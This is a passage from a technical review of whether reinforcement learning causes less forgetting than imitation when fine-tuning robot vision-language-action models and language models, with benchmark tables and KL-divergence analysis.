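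The method in that paper, VLM2VLA, writes the movements in ordinary text instead. Its developers had Google's Gemini models split recorded robot demonstrations into steps, each with a subtask ("move to lid handle"), a rough plan ("move primarily downward and slightly right") and a list of movements as plain numbers. Labeling the whole dataset cost about $900. The base model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, already gave these text actions much higher probability than rare tokens. Training therefore had less to change, and the developers could use LoRA alone, at rank 16, in about 300 GPU-hours.

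They then asked the robot models ordinary questions about images. The table gives scores on four of the 12 benchmarks. The last column gives scores for a version of VLM2VLA that differs only in that it writes digits as rare tokens.

| Benchmark | OpenVLA's base model | OpenVLA | Gemma 3 | VLM2VLA | VLM2VLA with rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general visual reasoning) | 38.8 | 0 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
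| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 42.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 17.5 | 0 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 30.8 | 0 | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of its base model's score on these benchmarks, while OpenVLA scored zero. This is probably because OpenVLA no longer produces usable answers in words, not because it has stopped recognizing what is in an image.

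The last column shows that LoRA was the main reason the model kept its knowledge, because the version with rare tokens kept about as much. But that version used its knowledge less when it controlled a robot. In one test, the robot had to lift whichever object lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of attempts and the rare-token version in 30%. VLM2VLA also did much better than OpenVLA at picking up a carrot when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi.

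OpenVLA, which was trained on far more robot data, still did better on simple familiar tasks. VLM2VLA needed a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each set of movements and could not rotate the gripper. The paper covers the step from vision-language model to robot policy, so it doesn't show whether VLM2VLA would resist lock-in if a user then fine-tuned it on a single task.

### When the reward depends on the instruction

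RL can strengthen grounding only if the reward depends on the instruction and the instruction varies within a scene. For example, a scene might have a mug and a bowl next to a plate, with an instruction that names one of them at random. If the robot earns a reward for putting either object on the plate, a policy that always takes the mug earns full reward. If only the named object counts, that policy succeeds half the time, and a policy that follows the instruction succeeds every time. The updates for "mug" and "bowl" then push the policy in opposite directions for the same image, so it can succeed at both only by using the words.

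This works only if the policy sometimes takes the bowl. If it always takes the mug, it fails every time it is told to take the bowl and succeeds every time it is told to take the mug. RL learns nothing when every attempt at an instruction has the same outcome, so the policy's success rate would stay at 50%. Most RL runs start with a short round of imitation, and if that round uses only one instruction per scene, it could teach the policy to ignore instructions in a way that RL can't undo.

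RL might preserve grounding even if the reward doesn't depend on reading the instruction, because RL tends to change the policy less than imitation does. But this would depend on the updates staying small, and the reward would not correct any loss of grounding.

Most experiments comparing RL with imitation lack the conditions under which a policy can learn grounding from the reward. Liu and colleagues rewarded only the right object, but their training scenes held one object and one plate, so there was no wrong object to pick up. Their RL policy retained more of its success than the imitation policy when instructions were reworded and when it had to choose between two unseen objects, but it was also better at grasping unseen objects in general. The instructions in Hu and colleagues' held-out grocery tasks name new items, but the tasks come from the object suite, where a policy can do well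 with a blank instruction.

Fei and colleagues used the same reworded instructions to test OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, which Tan and colleagues made by adding RL to OpenVLA-OFT.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | RIPT-VLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80.5 | 99.7 |
| Object | 99.0 | 80.8 |
| Goal | 53.2 | 45.4 |
| Long-horizon | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| All | 79.5 | 77.5 |

RL made almost no difference on average. The goal suite is the most informative because the policy needs the instruction there, and RL scored 8 points lower on it. With 410 attempts per policy, that difference is barely larger than chance would explain. The result makes sense if the RL stage used LIBERO's original wording, because the reward could then teach the policy to tell the ten familiar sentences apart but not to understand new ones.

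Two studies from late 2026 report better results with RL, but both train models that work differently from a VLA. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner, a nine-billion-parameter model that directs other software to move the robot. On LIBERO-PRO's changed instructions and swapped positions, the planner succeeded in 18.1% of attempts before training, 65.1% after imitation and 71.0% after further RL. Imitation provided most of the gain in grounding, and RL added to it.

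In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B with RL alone. The model reasons in words and then writes the gripper's next movement as text, much as VLM2VLA does. It received a reward of 1 for completing the named task and 0 otherwise, and its training included LIBERO's goal suite, where the instruction matters. RL raised its success on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeded 57.4% of the time. After further RL on two tasks in another simulator, its average score on nine reasoning, coding and vision benchmarks was 0.15 points below the base model's.

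The paper compares the 57.4% with 0.75% for π0.5, which learned by imitation. The 0.75% comes from LIBERO-PRO's published scores, so it almost certainly reflects the faulty instructions, and the corrected 26% is a fairer comparison. The remaining gap could come from RL, but the two models also differ in size, pretraining and the way they control the arm, and Tang and colleagues did not train a version of their own model by imitation. Reasoning is another possible cause, since their model's success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when they set it to reason about a quarter as long before each movement.

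## Why do robot results match language-model findings, and where do they differ?

In both robots and language models, RL usually causes less forgetting than imitation. The leading explanation is that RL changes a model's behavior less while teaching it the new task. Nearly all the measurements behind this explanation come from language models, and the robot results only partly fit it. RL needed safeguards on robots that it didn't need on language models, and it hardly improved the robots' relative visual robustness. Researchers also disagree about which RL algorithm suits robots.

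### Forgetting tracks distance from the base policy

The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found, regardless of training method, is the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned policies, measured on the new task. A trainer can therefore compute it without data from old tasks.

They first found the link in a toy task. A network with about 536,000 weights learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize pieces of clothing. It answered the digit question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity was correct, so an image of a 4 could be answered with any even digit. The team then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. For imitation, they arbitrarily picked one set of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, while for RL they rewarded every correct answer equally.

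Each method produced about 500 models, counting checkpoints saved during training. When the team plotted the loss of clothing skill against KL divergence, the models from all the methods lay along a single curve, with an R² of 0.96. This means that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Other measures did worse:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) | 0.96 |
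| KL(new‖base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two policies' answers | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Total weight change | 0.34 |

The link was looser in the team's language models, with an R² of 0.71. The team attributes the extra scatter to noise in its estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

The low scores for weight change are relevant to robots because Hu and colleagues used the size and direction of weight changes to explain their robot results. In the toy task, some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot.

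This correlation could arise simply because heavier training raises both KL divergence and forgetting. The team therefore calculated which correct labels were closest to the base network's own answers and trained a network to imitate them. It forgot less than the networks trained with RL. Imitating the answers of an RL-trained network also preserved clothing skill as well as RL did. Imitation therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting. In the toy task, the damage came from labels far from the base network's own answers.

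### An example with three outcomes

Suppose a base policy grasps a cup from the side 40% of the time, grasps it from the top 10% of the time, and misses the other 50%. If RL removes the misses and scales up the successes in proportion, the new policy grasps from the side 80% of the time and from the top 20%. Its divergence from the base policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base}) = 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}=0.69.$$

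Now suppose the demonstrations come from an operator who always grasps the cup from the top. A policy that imitates them perfectly has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$. Both policies always pick up the cup, but the imitation policy has moved much further from the base policy.

The result depends on the demonstrator. Demonstrations that only grasp from the side would give 0.92, while demonstrations with the same 80/20 mixture would give 0.69, as RL does. Imitation should therefore cause little drift when the demonstrations resemble what the base policy already does, so the choice of RT-1 as the demonstrator matters in the can experiment.

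The best predictor in the toy task was the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(base‖new). In this example, it becomes infinite if the new policy never misses, because the base policy often does. Real networks give almost every action at least a small probability, so the table leaves 1% of misses in each policy.

| Policy after training | KL(new‖base) | KL(base‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes scaled up in proportion (79.2% side, 19.8% top) | 0.64 | 1.61 |
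| Imitating side grasps (98% side, 1% top) | 0.82 | 1.83 |
| Imitating top grasps (1% side, 98% top) | 2.16 | 3.20 |

Both directions of the KL divergence rank the policies in the same order. Removing the misses alone adds 1.96 to KL(base‖new) in every row, so improving the policy requires some divergence from the base.

Authors disagree about which direction to call "forward". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures from the training target, not from the base policy.

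| Work | "Forward" KL | "Reverse" KL |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | KL(base‖new) | KL(new‖base) |
| Hu and colleagues | KL(new‖base) | Not used |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | KL(target‖new) | KL(new‖target) |

Hu and colleagues cite the toy-task finding about "forward" KL but write the formula for the opposite direction. This mistake matters little in practice, because the opposite direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

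### What the theorem covers

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(new‖base). The proof treats RL as repeating two steps, with each round starting from the updated policy. The first step discards the failed samples, which gives the always-successful distribution closest to the current policy. In the example, this is the 80/20 policy. The second step is a policy-gradient update that moves the network toward that distribution.

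The theorem requires the family of possible policies to have a particular mathematical shape, which the team acknowledges neural networks generally lack. It also requires each round to fit the reweighted distribution almost exactly, whereas a real update takes one small step toward it.

Training with small policy-gradient steps gives a different result from exact reweighting. Policy gradients strengthen each successful grasp in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so the more common side grasp gains faster than the top grasp. If the policy stores one adjustable score per grasp and takes tiny steps until misses fall to 1%, it grasps from the side about 96% of the time and from the top about 3%. Its KL(new‖base) is 0.76, compared with 0.64 for exact reweighting and 2.16 for imitating top grasps. RL therefore stays close to the base policy but loses some of the variety that it should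 keep according to the theorem.

The theorem covers a single choice, which is the condition that fits robots least well. A robot makes dozens of decisions per attempt, and each one changes what its camera sees next. Treating the whole attempt as one choice would solve this in a perfectly predictable simulator, but not where chance affects the outcome, because the theorem requires a policy that succeeds every time. If a cup slips half the time whatever the robot does, no such policy exists.

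For robots, Hu and colleagues argue less formally that policy gradients only reweight actions the current policy already samples. This holds for any single update, but many updates can add up to a large change in the policy.

None of the robot studies discussed so far plots forgetting against KL divergence for many fine-tuned policies, which would directly test whether the two are linked in robots. Shenfeld and colleagues claim this link only for moderate-sized language models and toy models, and their robot experiment compares only success rates. The 21 combinations of batch size and learning rate they tried in the can task would provide a range of policies for such a test, and OpenVLA's action probabilities would make the divergence easy to calculate.

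### Which part of RL protects old skills?

In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks for common sense, factual knowledge, coding and instruction following. Imitation caused the most forgetting in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on the other benchmarks. The mathematics demonstrations were solutions written by another model, DeepSeek R1.

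RL differs from imitation in two ways that could matter: it trains on the model's own answers, and it pushes the model away from wrong ones. On the science questions, the team tested all four combinations:

| Training data | No push away from wrong answers | Push away from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model's own answers | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
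| Answers from other models | Ordinary imitation: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The 1–0 version, which imitates the model's own latest correct answers, behaved like GRPO, so the source of the data appears to matter more than learning from failure. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL forgets less, but attributed this to learning from wrong answers.

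Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with more models. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, mathematics problems and two safety tests. GRPO improved performance on the trained task without a noticeable drop elsewhere. Imitating answers from a larger Llama model sometimes improved the trained task more but caused severe forgetting. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model then never reached the same performance on the trained task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

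Removing the explicit KL penalty that some versions of GRPO include made little difference in most cases. It mattered only for the Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty can't be the main reason that RL forgets less.

One of their results is hard to explain with the simplest version of the KL account. They had each model write answers before training, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to imitate them. According to the theorem's first step, no always-correct data is closer to the base model than its own correct answers. Yet this method caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain on the trained task.

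The difference may come from training on a fixed, finite sample. A long answer can be worded in many ways, and repeated training on a few of them pushes the model toward those exact sentences. The digit task had only five correct answers, so a sample could reflect much better how likely the base network was to give each one. Consistent with this, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially.

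This matters for robots because an attempt of 80 steps at seven tokens each is also a long sequence. Even successful attempts from the base policy itself might protect poorly against forgetting if they are recorded only once. Recording new successes in every round might work better. It would also suit flow-matching policies, because imitation doesn't need action probabilities, which are hard to compute for these policies and make RL difficult. The closest robot method is iRe-VLA, which imitates successful attempts from RL but also replays the original demonstrations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of imitating new successes.

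To explain why a model forgets less when trained on its own answers, Chen, Razin and colleagues simulated policies as bell curves on a line, with one target peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. With a single curve, RL lost slightly more of the overlap with the old peak than imitation did (0.70 against 0.64) for the same gain on the new one, because one curve can't cover both peaks. With two curves, imitation lost 0.12 of the old peak, while RL shifted the second curve and left the first almost unchanged.

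This result applies only partly to robots. A policy that outputs a single Gaussian distribution over actions for each scene resembles the case in which RL did worse, but it can still output different distributions for different scenes and instructions. Whether old and new skills compete depends on how much of the network they share.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how far imitation and RL degrade the groups of attention heads that carry out existing skills, using Qwen 2.5 on science questions. RL preserved more of these circuits but learned the new task more slowly. The study also suggests that KL divergence in the outputs does not fully predict forgetting. Part of the gap in preserved circuits could reflect how much each model had learned. Shenfeld and colleagues controlled for this in a related test by comparing models with similar accuracy on the new task.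 On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model's internal representations had a similarity of 0.94 to the base model's, compared with 0.56 for the imitation model.

The best-known language-model result on robustness is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues ran their robot comparison partly because of this paper, which they cite as evidence that imitation tends to memorize training data while RL does better outside the training conditions. Their results clearly support this for changes in movement, but barely for changes in appearance.

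### Language models that forget under RL

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* presents the main evidence against the idea that RL resists forgetting by nature. The paper trains Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, on its benchmark's five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy and NBT, which is calculated from the published averages using Hu and colleagues' formula.

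| Training | Right after each task (%) | After all five tasks (%) | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8 | 40.3 | 28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 17.7 |
| CPO, the authors' method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 3.0 |

GRPO caused about half as much forgetting as imitation, which matches the direction of the earlier findings. But its loss of 13.6 points per task is far more than the 0.3 that Hu and colleagues measured for a robot policy. The model's average score on 11 general benchmarks outside the training sequence also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after imitation.

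One proposed explanation for the forgetting is that the KL penalty in methods such as GRPO compares the new and old policies on the current task, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks. On this explanation, KL divergence on the new task can stand in for divergence on the old ones only when the tasks are similar. In the reported results, the penalty reduced forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn, and it didn't consistently improve final accuracy across the three model sizes tested.

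CPO, a method related to elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It needs no stored data, and the paper shows that it keeps KL divergence on old tasks much lower than GSPO does.

The paper and Shenfeld and colleagues disagree less than it first appears. Divergence on the new task may predict forgetting across many runs with the same pair of tasks, but not equally well for every pair. The choice of tasks could also explain why robots looked so stable. The tasks in Hu and colleagues' spatial sequence were nearly identical, so a policy that stayed close to its old behavior on one task probably stayed close on the others. A test on dissimilar tasks, such as drawers after cans, would better show whether task similarity explains the stability.

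The authors also prove a limit on how much a model can forget:

$$|\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{before}})-\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{after}})| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Here $\eta_{\text{old}}$ is the average reward on the old task, $B$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, $H$ is the number of decisions, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per decision, KL(before‖after), in situations the earlier policy visits on the old task. The formula was derived for text, but the same reasoning works for robots because the physics is the same for both policies and cancels out.

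The limit is loose for a robot because $H$ is large. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 80 steps, so it succeeds 92% of the time. If fine-tuning raises that chance to 1%, success falls to 45%. The KL divergence is only about 0.007 per step, but the formula allows a drop of up to 52 points. The same change would lower a language model's accuracy by less than one point on multiple-choice questions answered with a single token. Robots may therefore forget more at a given per-step divergence than a single-answer benchmark would suggest, although a policy that can recover from its mistakes would lose less.

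### Why did robots need LoRA and a large model?

Hu and colleagues report that on-policy RL alone did not prevent forgetting in their robot policies, although it had in earlier language-model studies. Their policy collapsed when they trained all its weights without LoRA, and a small network also collapsed. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that every method they used on language models made full-rank changes to the weight matrices. LoRA cannot produce such changes, so they evidently trained the whole model.

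The robot collapse is compatible with the idea that KL divergence drives forgetting. If that idea is right, the policy trained without LoRA must have drifted a long way from the base policy during its thousands of attempts, which would contradict the further claim that on-policy training keeps the divergence small. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the divergence, so the collapse could also have had another cause.

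The learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$, was within the range that Shenfeld and colleagues used for RL on language models ($1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$). But the number and size of the updates differed, so the total change could still have been much larger.

Another possible reason is that the robot's skills were less firmly established. Before RL, OpenVLA-OFT had trained on only ten demonstrations for the spatial suite, whereas common-sense reasoning and code appeared throughout the language models' vast pretraining text. A moderate change to the weights may be enough to erase a skill learned from ten examples. The difference in the number of decisions per attempt would make the loss worse.

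Model size may matter a great deal up to a few billion parameters and little after that, which would explain why the evidence seems to conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by imitation on science questions, and the larger models forgot just as much as the smaller ones to reach the same accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared models with 7 billion and 12 million parameters, a nearly 600-fold difference.

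Hu and colleagues didn't train the small network by imitation, or the large one by imitation without LoRA. In the toy digit task, a network with only 536,000 weights and no LoRA forgot less under RL than under imitation, but it still forgot. Similarly, RL might have caused less forgetting in the collapsed robot policies than imitation would have, but still enough to make them collapse.

### Better vision does not mean more robust vision

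Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, found that the training method changes how well a multimodal model (a language model that also takes images) sees. Their main experiments compared imitation with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Both methods used the same images, questions and good answers. DPO's lead was largest on tasks that depend on detail, such as reading charts, and only about 0.3 points on tasks that depend on general knowledge.

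They then detached the vision encoder and tested it alone. They froze it and trained a simple classifier on its features to recognize objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They repeated the comparison with GRPO on a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL:

| Test | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that depend on visual detail | 58.0 | 61.4 |
| Reading text and charts | 69.0 | 73.3 |
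| General knowledge | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet, vision encoder alone | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Outlining objects, vision encoder alone | 33.7 | 35.5 |

The explanation for forgetting doesn't account for these gains, because DPO used a fixed set of answer pairs and so its advantage can't come from on-policy data. Song and colleagues suggest that contrasting a good answer with a bad one focuses training on the parts of the image that distinguish them. When they traced the training signal back to the image, DPO's signal was concentrated on the region relevant to the question, while imitation's was scattered. They acknowledge that imitation had no wrong answers to learn from, so giving it some might narrow the gap.

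Robots showed no comparable gain in relative robustness. In Liu and colleagues' tests of changed appearance, the RL and imitation policies both kept 82% of their normal success. However, Song and colleagues tested how well a multimodal model sees ordinary images, while the 82% figure measures how much of its success a policy keeps when the images change. RL also had a higher absolute success rate than imitation under every change in appearance, which is closer to what Song and colleagues measured.

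The tasks may also explain the difference. The right answer to a question about a chart depends on small details, so the reward reflects how accurately the model sees them. In the pick-and-place task, the policy only needs to find one object and one plate, and a reward for placing the object reveals little about whether an error came from perception or movement. The gains might transfer better if a robot's reward depended on fine visual distinctions, such as choosing between two nearly identical connectors.

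Frozen vision encoders can't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA's encoders with LoRA, and Song and colleagues fully trained theirs in their main experiments.

### PPO or GRPO?

GRPO was the main RL algorithm in most of these language-model studies. Liu and colleagues found that it did worse than PPO on robots, but Hu and colleagues found that it worked well in the same simulator.

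GRPO worked for Hu and colleagues on LIBERO and for Jin and colleagues on two-armed robots, so the changing scenes that Liu and colleagues blame can't be a general barrier. Shenfeld and colleagues taught OpenVLA to pick up a can using plain REINFORCE, which also has no critic.

The formula for the advantage may be part of the problem. Hu and colleagues compared the total reward of each attempt with the others in its group. In one version, Liu and colleagues instead normalized individual rewards, using only the steps that received a reward. Suppose that out of eight attempts, two grasp the object and place it, two only grasp it, and four do neither. If grasping earns 0.1 and placing earns 1.0, the group receives 0.1 four times and 1.0 twice, with a mean of 0.4. An attempt that only grasps the object then gets an advantage of about −0.71, while an attempt that does neither gets zero, so training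 would discourage grasping without penalizing complete failure.

This can explain only some of the gap, because Liu and colleagues also tried a version that counted the zero rewards at every other step. That version penalizes complete failure but still did worse than PPO, as did versions in which every attempt in a group started from the same scene.

Task difficulty probably matters more. Liu and colleagues trained on far more varied scenes than Hu and colleagues, who used one object at a time, a fixed table and plate, and 160 possible starting arrangements. A PPO critic can learn which starting positions are harder and judge progress within an attempt. GRPO gives all the actions in an attempt the same credit, so it has to average out much more noise, but a narrower task has less noise to average out.

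GRPO also gives every token in a language model's answer the same credit, but the groups are much larger. Shenfeld and colleagues compared 64 answers to each question, while Hu and colleagues compared eight robot attempts. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no success, so the policy learns nothing from them, compared with about 0.1% of groups of 64. Generating another answer is quick for a language model, whereas a robot has to reset the scene and run the whole attempt again. The warm-up helped because at 50% success, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain no success.

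The two findings may also be compatible. In Hu and colleagues' ManiSkill runs, the policy had 10,240 attempts of up to 80 steps at each task, which is at most 819,200 steps per task and about 3.3 million over four tasks. In Poyarkov and colleagues' reproduction of the pick-and-place experiment, PPO reached 92% success after two million steps on the full range of objects and tables. The tasks and success rates aren't directly comparable, but these results suggest that GRPO can improve a robot policy while still learning more slowly than PPO.

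A fair test would run both algorithms on the same scenes, with the same total reward per attempt and the same number of steps, and measure old skills as well as new ones. Liu and colleagues compared the algorithms only on how well they learned the task. It is not known whether a critic also helps a policy keep its old skills, because all the direct evidence that RL forgets less than imitation in VLAs comes from REINFORCE or GRPO.
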